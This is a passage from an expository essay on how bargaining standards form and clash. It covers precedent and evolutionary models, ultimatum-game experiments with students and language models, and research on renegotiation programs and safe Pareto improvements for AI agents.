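This continues until the Alices get about $67. At that point, either side would lose 1.5% of its utility by giving up a dollar, and it takes about 15 mistakes to move the convention in either direction. The two percentages match at Nash's solution, so precedent leads to the same division as van Damme's procedure and ordinary haggling. People need to know only their own preferences and the record of past demands, and nobody has to report a utility function.

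Young also found that the class with more information does better, because it takes more mistakes to fill a larger sample. The Alices would end up with $80 if they sampled twice as many demands as the Bobs. But if people sometimes switch classes, the only stable convention is an equal split.

These results concern the very long run. Ten people rarely make the same mistake at about the same time, and until they do, the population keeps whatever convention it reached first. The people in Young's model also never try to influence the record. Suppose one company plays Alice's side in all of 10,000 deals a year. If it deliberately demands $51 in 150 of them, it loses $50 each time, or $7,500. Most Bobs will then find enough of these demands in their samples to settle for $49, and the company can demand $51 in every deal, which brings in nearly $10,000 a year more. It can then repeat the process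 to get $52. Learning from other people's deals protects Bob only if no single party takes part in many of them.

### When successful demands spread

People can also learn by copying those who earn more. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In his model, people with fixed demands meet at random to divide a cake, and demands that earn more become more common.

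Suppose pairs of people divide $10 by each demanding $4, $5 or $6, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the total. If everybody demands $5, nobody gains by switching, so an equal split is stable. A population in which two thirds demand $4 and one third demand $6 is also stable. Those who demand $4 always get it, and those who demand $6 get it two thirds of the time, which also averages $4. A newcomer who demanded $5 would get nothing a third of the time and average only $3.33. This population loses a fifth of its money, because two people who demand $6 get nothing and two who demand $4 leave $2 unclaimed.

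The division a population reaches depends on its starting point. Skyrms's simulations, which used a ten-slice cake and 10,000 random starting points, reached an equal division about 62% of the time.

The odds improve if people meet their own kind more often than chance would have it. Suppose that with probability e a person meets someone with the same demand, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. In the mixed population, greedy people average $4 only if they still meet a modest person two thirds of the time. A newcomer who demands $5 also meets a modest person two thirds of the time, meets another like himself with probability e, and so averages

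5 × (2/3 + e).

This is more than $4 when e is above about 13%. Agents who can read each other's procedures could seek out partners with the same standard and pass this threshold easily. That gives fair dealers an advantage over greedy ones, who do badly with each other. Choosing partners doesn't help Alice and Bob if they disagree and can deal only with each other.

Copying success is safer than copying claims, because nobody copies a person who loses money by overclaiming. But copying success seems to favour low offers in the ultimatum game, where a responder who refuses an offer always earns less than she would by accepting. In standard evolutionary models, in which strategies that earn more always spread, refusal dies out and offers shrink to almost nothing. Modellers have usually avoided this result by letting players recognise each other's strategies or build reputations.

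Rand, Tarnita and colleagues found in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that noise can have the same effect. In their simulations, each of 100 players has an amount to offer and a minimum to accept, and plays every other player in both roles. A randomly chosen player then copies another player's strategy, usually a high earner's but sometimes a lower earner's, or occasionally tries a random strategy instead. Unless players copy high earners very reliably, the most common strategy is to refuse some positive offers and to offer more than one's own minimum. For some settings, average offers fall between 30% and 50% of the money and average minimums between 20% and 35%, as in experiments with people.

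Willingness to refuse low offers survives because refusing can hurt a rival more than it hurts the person who refuses. Suppose new strategies are so rare that only two are ever present at once, and that some players offer and demand $3 of $10 while the rest offer and demand $2. When a $3 player proposes to a $2 player, she keeps $7 and her rival gets $3. When the $2 player proposes, the $3 player refuses and both get nothing. Refusing costs her $2 and her rival $8, so she finishes the two rounds $4 ahead.

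A higher demand beats more rivals but by less. Let x be the fraction of the money that a player both offers and demands. She leads a less demanding rival by 1 − 2x, and her lead over a more demanding one, who demands y, is 2y − 1. This second number is negative if y is below one half. Averaged over all possible rivals, her lead is

2x − 3x²,

which is largest when x is one third. When players constantly try new strategies, earning money from a random opponent matters more than beating one rival. The best strategy is then to offer half and accept everything. Between these extremes, the commonest strategy is a compromise. With 100 players, very noisy copying and a random choice 2% of the time, it offers $3.75 of $10 and accepts no less than $2.50.

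Rand and colleagues tested two predictions on 140 online workers, who played for 40 cents. People who said they found it harder to tell who around them was successful made higher offers and higher demands. People who said first impressions were unreliable made higher offers but not higher demands. Both results fit the model, though survey answers about daily life are a rough measure of how noisy someone's learning was.

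Even with this noise, the minimum that evolves is well below half. Programs that compare their earnings exactly would copy the best earner almost every time, and offers and demands then fall close to zero. These programs would have to rely on reading each other's policies instead.

### What human responders do

The ultimatum game acceptance rates quoted earlier come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In its second study, 306 students at a Californian university each answered 20 offers from a $10 pot, four at each value from $1 to $5. They also took a reflection test of 17 puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The table compares all the students with the 96 who solved at least five puzzles. The figures for those 96 are read from a graph. The last two columns show the rejection rule with a penalty of two cents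 per dollar.

| Offer | All students accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects | Rule accepts | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 | 83.0% | $4.98 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 | 70.9% | $4.96 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 | 61.8% | $4.94 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 | 54.7% | $4.92 |

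An offer of $5 is narrowly the best against the whole group, but $4 is better by 57 cents against the high scorers. That advantage would disappear only if the high scorers accepted $4 offers less than about 82.5% of the time.

Reflection may not have made high scorers lenient. Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that high scorers may be better at suppressing an angry impulse to refuse, or may simply understand the game better. High scorers accepted offers of every size more often, including fair ones, which fits the second explanation. The test scores explained only about 2% of the variation in acceptance. More than 80% of the students were women, and only a random few received money for their choices, which may have made refusing more attractive.

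De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, found harsher responders among 403 psychology students in Belgium. The students accepted 98% of equal splits of €10 but only 45% of €3 offers, 17% of €2 offers and 11% of €1 offers. A proposer would therefore earn €4.90 on average from offering an equal split and 99 cents from offering €1. Students who scored higher on a reflection test again accepted more unfair offers, but their scores made no difference to how often they accepted equal splits.

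Few of the students can have been refusing at random, although these averages look as if they were. If every Californian student had accepted each $3 offer with probability 45%, their individual acceptance rates over four such offers would have had a standard deviation of about 0.25. If 45% of them had accepted all four and the others none, it would have been about 0.50. The actual figure was 0.42. Most students seem to have had a fairly firm minimum, and the gradual decline in the table comes mainly from differences between their minimums.

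That protects responders only while proposers can't tell them apart. Suppose every student in the table has a fixed minimum and the proposer can read it. He offers $1 to the 20% who will take it, $2 to the next 7%, and so on up to $5. He then expects to keep about $6.51 instead of $4.80. A population that learned its habits in anonymous dealings could lose much of its protection once proposers could read its members' minimums.

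People also learn different standards in different places. CORE Econ reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half. They may have disliked unequal outcomes even when they gained from them, or wanted to avoid owing a favour for a large gift. A proposer from elsewhere who raised such an offer after a refusal would make it less acceptable.

### Whether proposers learn from refusals

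A proposer can learn from refusals to make fair offers only if he works out which offer earns him the most. Qi, Xu and colleagues made this easy in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (2022). They had 634 students in China each make 200 offers to a computer, dividing 200 points each time. The students could offer 50, 100, 150 or 200 points, which the computer accepted with fixed probabilities of 44%, 55%, 70% and 100%. These offers therefore earned the proposer 66, 55, 35 and 0 points on average. About two thirds of the students could check the probabilities on screen at any time, and the rest had to learn them.

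The best offer was 50. Students who had to learn the probabilities offered 90.8 on average, and those who could see them still offered 74.4. Average offers fell only slightly with experience, from 92.6 in the first 50 rounds to 88.5 in the last 50 for the group that had to learn, and from 76.8 to 72.3 for the group that didn't.

A wish to be fair to a computer can hardly explain this, and Qi and colleagues point instead to how the students handled risk and probability. Students who were very risk-averse offered more, as did those who failed a simple probability test. The test asked them to guess a number ten times, when it was 1 with probability 70% and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is to guess 1 every time, but more than half of the students mixed their guesses.

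The students missed a 20% difference between the best and second-best offers. With a two-cent penalty, the rejection rule makes a $5 offer only 0.4% better than a $4 offer. A proposer who kept offering $4 would find it very hard to discover this from his results, because even after 12,000 offers, chance would typically shift his average by about two cents. If the responder accepted $4 only 75% of the time, offering it would cost the proposer 50 cents on average, and about a hundred offers would usually be enough to reveal the loss. A two-cent penalty therefore works on proposers who can read the policy and do the arithmetic, but those who learn by trial and error need a larger one. Risk aversion helps in both cases, because the responder always accepts $5.

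### Sincere disagreement between people

In the usual ultimatum experiment, nobody has earned the money, so most people have the same idea of what is fair. Birkeland and Tungodden's *Fairness motivation in bargaining* describes an experiment in which people first earned money by typing text at a randomly assigned high or low price per word. The two people in each pair then took turns proposing how to divide their combined earnings, which shrank by 4% with each round of delay.

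The 15 pairs whose members had typed the same amount at the same price all split the money equally, and only one needed more than five rounds. In the other 97 pairs, about half of the divisions were unequal, and 22 pairs needed more than five rounds, by which time they had lost at least 18% of the money. Almost everyone in the experiment thought an unequal division could be justified when the contributions differed, but they could divide the money by several standards: equally, by the amount typed or by the value earned.

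Birkeland and Tungodden's model shows how such differences can prevent any deal. If the total is 1, a person who gets x but thinks s is fair has utility

x − β(x − s)²,

where β measures how much they care about fairness. If there is no deal, their utility is 0. Suppose one person did 80% of the work, but low prices mean that it accounts for only a quarter of the value. She thinks work should count and claims 80%. The other thinks value should count and claims 75%. If β is 8 for both, she would rather have no deal than accept less than 54%, and he won't accept less than 50%. They can't both be satisfied, although either would take half or a little more. Estimates of the average β from two earlier experiments are 6.0 and 7.7. At 6.0 these two people could just reach a deal, and at 7.7 they couldn't.

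Birkeland and Tungodden prove that if a deal is possible, a person who gets less than they consider fair under Nash's solution would get more by raising their idea of a fair share or caring more about it. For example, if Alice and Bob both have a β of 2 and think $5 each is fair, Alice gets $5. If she comes to believe that she deserves $7.50, her share rises to about $5.79. She would gain just as much money by persuading Bob that she believed it. So someone whose past experience happened to give them a self-serving standard is better off, at least until they meet a person with an equally strong standard of their own.

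### Agents that learn separately

Machines can form incompatible standards in the same way. In 2021, before language models became the usual way to build agents, Stastny, Riché and colleagues trained small learning agents in repeated games (*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*). They imagined companies training negotiating systems separately and then having them negotiate with each other. In one game, two players received a payoff only if they chose the same one of two options. One option had the higher total payoff, while the other gave more to the worse-off player.

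Agents trained together nearly always found an efficient outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also usually cooperated with agents from other training runs. But in the games with two reasonable standards, agents trained to maximise the total did badly with agents trained to avoid inequality. Agents with no explicit standard also failed, because different training runs had settled on different outcomes. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some agents mistook the other side's standard for cheating and punished it.

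Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one, and called such agents norm-adaptive. When a norm-adaptive agent notices that its partner is following another standard in its set, it draws a new standard at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards in the set. These agents came close to the Pareto frontier whenever their sets shared a standard, and failed when they did not.

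A flexible agent always follows a stubborn partner's standard. Suppose one standard gives Alice $6 of $10 and the other gives Bob $6. Two flexible agents get $5 each on average, a stubborn agent gets $6 from a flexible one and leaves it $4, and two stubborn agents get nothing. When stubborn agents are rare, they earn more than flexible ones. If successful agents spread, the population settles at one stubborn agent in five, and everyone averages $4.80 instead of the $5 they would average if all were flexible.

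The rejection rule can take away the stubborn agent's advantage. If a flexible agent gives in to a stubborn one slightly less than five times in six, the stubborn agent expects less than $5. But the flexible agent's average in those meetings falls from $4 to about $3.33, because both agents get nothing about one time in six.

Stastny and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose each standard is an equilibrium when both agents follow it, so that neither can gain by switching to another program. If a program that follows Alice's standard meets one that follows Bob's, Bob can't get more than $4, because otherwise he would have gained by switching to that program when both were following Alice's standard. Alice can't get more than $4 for the same reason. Armstrong's rule gives each of them exactly $4, so a program that does better than this against a range of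 other standards must be open to exploitation. Programs can also do much worse if each permanently punishes any departure from its own standard, because they end up punishing each other.

Language models have learned about fairness from human text, so they might share a standard. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, had six models play the ultimatum game with stakes from $10 to $10,000, usually 50 times for each combination of stake and players. The models played for themselves or advised a human, and faced a human or another AI. All six were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

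| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Each model's average offer is higher than its own average minimum, so judging by these averages, each would reach a deal with a copy of itself. When the proposer and responder are different models, 10 of the 30 possible pairings would end in a refusal, including all five in which GPT-5 mini makes the offer.

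Some of these models also had little resembling a fixed standard, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 offered more than 90% of the money, on average, when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advised a human. Most of the models also offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful made some of them too generous. When explaining their offers, the models often treated refusal as the main danger and gave money away to avoid it. Mistral, for instance, advised a human to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. When Llama 3.3 made offers to another AI for itself, it gave up about 96% of what Araujo and Uhlig estimate it could have earned.

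These models couldn't read each other's policies, unlike the models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, which submitted programs. A proposer that could read GPT-5 mini's minimum would have no reason to offer it more than 1%, while one that could read Mistral's would have to offer about half. If the models then learned from their earnings, GPT-5 mini would have a reason to raise its minimum. Mistral would too, as long as its partners kept giving in.

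## Limiting the loss when standards still differ

If Alice and Bob never share a standard, their demands will sometimes clash, but they may be able to make a clash less damaging. Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win with probability 60%, and each side would lose 30 from the war, so the first can expect 30 from fighting and the second 10. If they instead hold a lottery that gives the first country the territory with probability 60%, they can expect 60 and 40. Neither has accepted the other's view of who deserves the territory or given up the advantage its army provides. The idea of a lottery at the same odds comes from DiGiovanni and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

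The lottery is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Both countries gain if they would otherwise have fought, and nothing changes if they would have settled peacefully.

The two countries do have to bargain over the lottery's odds. If each thinks it would win a war 70% of the time, each expects 40 from war, and any lottery that gives the first country a 40% to 60% chance of winning would suit both.

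### Changing the game without predicting it

The term comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission and has no idea how likely the commissions are to start a war. If both commissions send an army to demand the desert, the countries fight and each gets −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other, whose army stays at home, gets 0. If both armies stay at home, each country gets 1. A country without an army loses 5 to one that has an army, so both raise armies.

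Each parliament can improve on this by forbidding its commission to raise an army, on condition that the other parliament does the same. Each commission can still send its country's leader to demand the desert. The payoffs are the same as before, except that if both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. Each parliament also tells its commission to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, for instance by paying it accordingly. The commissions therefore have the same incentives as before. If they would have gone to war, both leaders now demand the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the result is unchanged.

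This argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require any probabilities. The artificial −3 is essential because if the commissions treated the clash as harmless, both would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have got 2 would get only 1.

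Oesterheld has since raised a problem with this justification, and DiGiovanni discusses the problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The new instructions are better for both countries than telling the commissions to play the original game, but a parliament might do better still with some other instruction. One response is to look for a change that helps the parties whatever strategies they would otherwise have chosen.

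### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues do this for programs that can read each other. Their Scheduling Game is the earlier problem of two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time to meet:

| Slots named | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

As before, the blunt program always names its owner's favourite slot, and the crafty one does the same except against a blunt one, when it gives way. The blunt program therefore gets 3 against a crafty one and 0 against another blunt one, while any other program gets at most 1 against either. If a person expects to meet only these two programs, the blunt program is the best choice when the chance of meeting the crafty one is above one in three. Two people can both reasonably believe that the chance is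 that high, and if both then choose the blunt program, they get nothing.

Either person could put their program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It reads the other program and checks whether that is a renegotiation program too.
2. If it is, it works out the default outcome, meaning what the two original programs would have done against each other.
3. It applies its own renegotiation function to the default outcome, does the same with the other program's function, and compares the results. A renegotiation function replaces some outcomes with ones that are better for at least one side and worse for neither.
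4. If the results match, it plays its part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, it runs its original program as usual.

Suppose both original programs are blunt, and both renegotiation functions replace any mismatch with slot 3. The default outcome is slot 1 against slot 2, worth (0, 0). After renegotiation, both programs choose slot 3 and each person gets 1. If one of the original programs had been crafty, it would have given way to the blunt one, and there would have been nothing to renegotiate. The blunt program's owner therefore still has a chance of getting 3.

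Using a renegotiation program can still make a player worse off if other programs respond unfavourably to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming players are certain that, if two programs don't end up renegotiating, each will respond to the other exactly as it would have responded to the original program inside. Under this assumption, renegotiation never makes its user worse off, so a player who breaks ties in its favour will always use it.

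The assumption is easy to violate by accident. The crafty program gives way only if the other program's text exactly matches the blunt program's. Putting the blunt program inside a renegotiation program changes the text, so an ordinary crafty program would no longer give way, and the blunt program's owner would get 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, the crafty program has to check for the blunt program inside the renegotiation program.

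### The Pareto meet minimum

The two renegotiation functions also have to match. If one replaces a mismatch with slot 3 and the other replaces it with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, the programs fall back on (0, 0), and the people have to bargain over renegotiation functions instead of slots.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm therefore uses the procedure described earlier. Each program announces a set of outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. A selection function then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap between the sets. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

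The payoffs that the players can be sure of getting in this way are called the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The lowest payoff for each person is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), and a person who gave in would also get 1. The main theorem is that, given certain beliefs about the other side, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least this far. If both are willing, a clash leaves neither worse off than giving in completely.

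To see why, suppose the programs would otherwise end up at (0, 0). The first person adds to her set every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and her at least 1. If he accepts any of these, both gain, and otherwise nothing changes. For the same reason, he can add every outcome that gives her exactly 1 and him at least 1. The only outcome they both add is (1, 1).

The outcomes she adds must depend on her counterpart. Suppose that with some counterparts she would have reached (2, 0.8). If she always added (1, 1), the selection function might pick that instead, leaving her with 1 instead of 2. With these counterparts, she therefore adds only outcomes that give her at least 2 and the other person exactly 1. The theorem also requires that the selection function leave nobody worse off when the only outcomes added to the overlap are ones that both sides like at least as much as the outcome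 it would have picked.

The theorem requires another no-punishment assumption, that he won't become tougher in response to her additions. This is plausible because the additions never give him more than he could get by giving in, so he has no reason to steer her towards them. It would be less plausible if she also added the coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each. If he had been willing to accept slot 1, he could now drop it from his set and get 2 instead of 1, while her payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

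This reluctance to offer more is why no better guarantee holds in general. Suppose the programs renegotiate for several rounds, and every round must leave both people better off. Suppose also that each person expects the other to make ever larger concessions and eventually to offer almost 3. Each person's best reply is then to concede as little as possible in each round, so they finish barely above (1, 1), although the coin toss would have given them 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs are possible in bargaining problems generally, however many rounds there are.

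How much the guarantee helps depends on how bad a breakdown would be. In the earlier game of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash, but a driver who swerves while the other goes straight gets −1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (−1, −1), which is far better than a crash. In the $10 ultimatum game, one efficient outcome gives everything to Alice and another gives everything to Bob, so the Pareto meet minimum is $0 each, the same as they would get from a refusal.

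Armstrong's rule gives each party what the other considers fair for it. It leads to the same point if both parties claim their favourite efficient outcome, and gives them more if their claims are more modest.

### Doubts about the guarantee

DiGiovanni identifies several weaknesses in these results in a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026. The centre studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

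The most specific problem, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out, is that the second algorithm offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates by announcing sets, even if that program is bargaining harder because of the offer. Suppose the second person can settle for the coin toss, worth 2 to him, or hold out for slot 2, worth 3. If failing would leave him with 0, he should hold out only if he thinks the chance of success is above two thirds. If he can count on a fallback of 1, a chance above one half is enough. An obvious fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

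The no-punishment assumptions may also fail if agents judge each other crudely. An agent may avoid examining another's program closely because it fears the other will exploit this. It may then check only whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements at all. If it refuses to use them itself, it might demand more from agents that do.

The proofs assume that the players choose their programs independently, but in practice one agent may be able to announce its commitment first and influence the other's choice. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, though DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully. Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to commitments that the agent didn't make, which is much harder than observing what the program does.

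Even if the fallback works as intended, it can encourage higher demands, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and a clash leads to a fight that destroys the money and costs each of them another $10. Each knows that a demand of $5 is safe and thinks the other will accept a demand of $8 with probability 70%. Without a fallback, demanding $8 is worth

0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6,

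so both demand $5 and get it. With a fallback of $0 instead of the fight, demanding $8 is worth $5.60. Both therefore demand $8 and get nothing. The fallback is better than the fight for any pair of demands, but knowing about it in advance has cost each of them $5.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Agents that choose renegotiation programs independently meet this condition automatically, because the original program still sets the demand. But Alice and Bob meet it too, since their programs demand $8 whether or not the other side takes part.

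The other condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to make the same demand as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Alice and Bob fail because, with that knowledge, they would have demanded $5. The AI system in the earlier example also fails, since it raises its claim because it is sure the other will join. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence is necessary, but DiGiovanni finds the argument for it less clear. The condition does at least ensure that adopting a safe Pareto improvement doesn't make an agent more likely to fight those who refuse it.

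Another obstacle, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, is that agents may refuse to take part because refusing makes them look more aggressive.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Governments and companies can't usually show each other exactly how they decide. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards from what the parties did. A court could enforce such promises, or the parties could keep them to protect their reputations.

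In one example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. If both send their navies, they go to war. Each country expects to be the only one to send its navy, which would be worth 5 to it. No outcome gives the two countries more than 7 in total, so no fixed agreement can give each the 5 it expects.

The countries can still agree to play a "token game". They first promise to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each combination of choices. Each then writes "announcement" or "navy" on paper, and they reveal their choices together. Each country's expected payoff from the lottery is 2 plus 0.6 times what it would have got if they had really made those choices.

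| Choices | Really making them | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table gives −5.5 for the last case, but their scaling implies −4, which the countries can reach by tossing a coin between joint control and war.) Every result is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

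The token game doesn't encourage higher demands because it improves all the payoffs in proportion. In both games, a country should choose "navy" only if it thinks the other has less than about a 23% chance of choosing it too. However, when both choose "navy", they still go to war half of the time. If they replaced war with something harmless without changing the other results, each would have more reason to choose "navy".

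Parties can also promise not to use certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Finding a suitable token game is much easier if the results can be lotteries. If the parties can prove what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace any inefficient result with a better one. That could avoid war altogether, but such proof will be harder for a government to provide than for a program.

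### Combining a fallback with the rejection rule

A safe Pareto improvement makes a clash less harmful, whereas the rejection rule discourages the demands that lead to one. To use the rejection rule, a responder needs a standard of fairness and has to know what a fair deal, the actual offer and a refusal are each worth to the proposer. Parties to a renegotiation or a token game don't need a standard of fairness, but they have to know enough about both sides' payoffs to see that the change helps both. In a renegotiation, they also have to read each other's programs.

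Suppose again that a fight over the $10 destroys the money and costs each side another $10. Alice and Bob each claim $6, and Alice offers Bob $4. Bob thinks Alice's fair share is $4. The table leaves out the small extra penalty that would make her strictly prefer a fair offer.

| Bob's policy and the result of a refusal | Bob accepts | Alice expects | Bob expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
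| Always refuse, then fight | 0% | −$10.00 | −$10.00 | $30.00 |
| Always refuse, then both get $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Rejection rule, then fight | 87.5% | $4.00 | $2.25 | $3.75 |
| Same acceptance rate, then both get $0 | 87.5% | $5.25 | $3.50 | $1.25 |
| Recalculated rejection rule, then both get $0 | 66.7% | $4.00 | $2.67 | $3.33 |

The fourth row makes overclaiming profitable, even though it looks best, because Alice expects $5.25 instead of the $4 Bob considers fair. A milder breakdown penalises her less, so Bob has to refuse more often. After he recalculates how often to refuse, the fallback reduces the average loss by only 42 cents. It helps far more when the other side ignores the rejection rule or two stubborn programs meet, because it prevents a fight that would otherwise be certain.

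The two can work together only if the fallback gives the proposer less than the responder thinks fair. If a refusal led to a coin toss for the $10, Alice would expect $5 from it, and Bob couldn't make her regret a greedy offer however often he refused. The Pareto meet minimum never gives her more than her fair share under any efficient standard, because no efficient outcome gives her less than that minimum. It can equal her fair share if Bob's standard is extreme, and he would then have to refuse every lower offer.

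DiGiovanni describes another approach for threats, using policies under which an agent responds to a harmless substitute threat as it would to the real one. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver threatens to crash unless the other swerves, and she swerves 97% of the time. Suppose he could instead threaten to wreck only his own car, which would lose him 99 and her nothing, and she would give in just as often. He would prefer this threat because he loses slightly less by carrying it out. He then expects 1.88 instead of 1.85, which is still less than the 2 he would get from a fair coin toss, so he is still deterred from threatening. Her expected loss falls from 3.97 to 0.97 because she no longer risks a crash.

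The threatener has to believe that the target will take the substitute threat as seriously as the original. The target can make this more credible by sending an agent with a surrogate goal, meaning that the agent really dislikes what the substitute threat would do. DiGiovanni warns that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands knowing that it would suffer if the other side carried out the threat. If the demands come first, whoever sets them can expect the surrogate goal to absorb the harm, and has less reason to keep them moderate.
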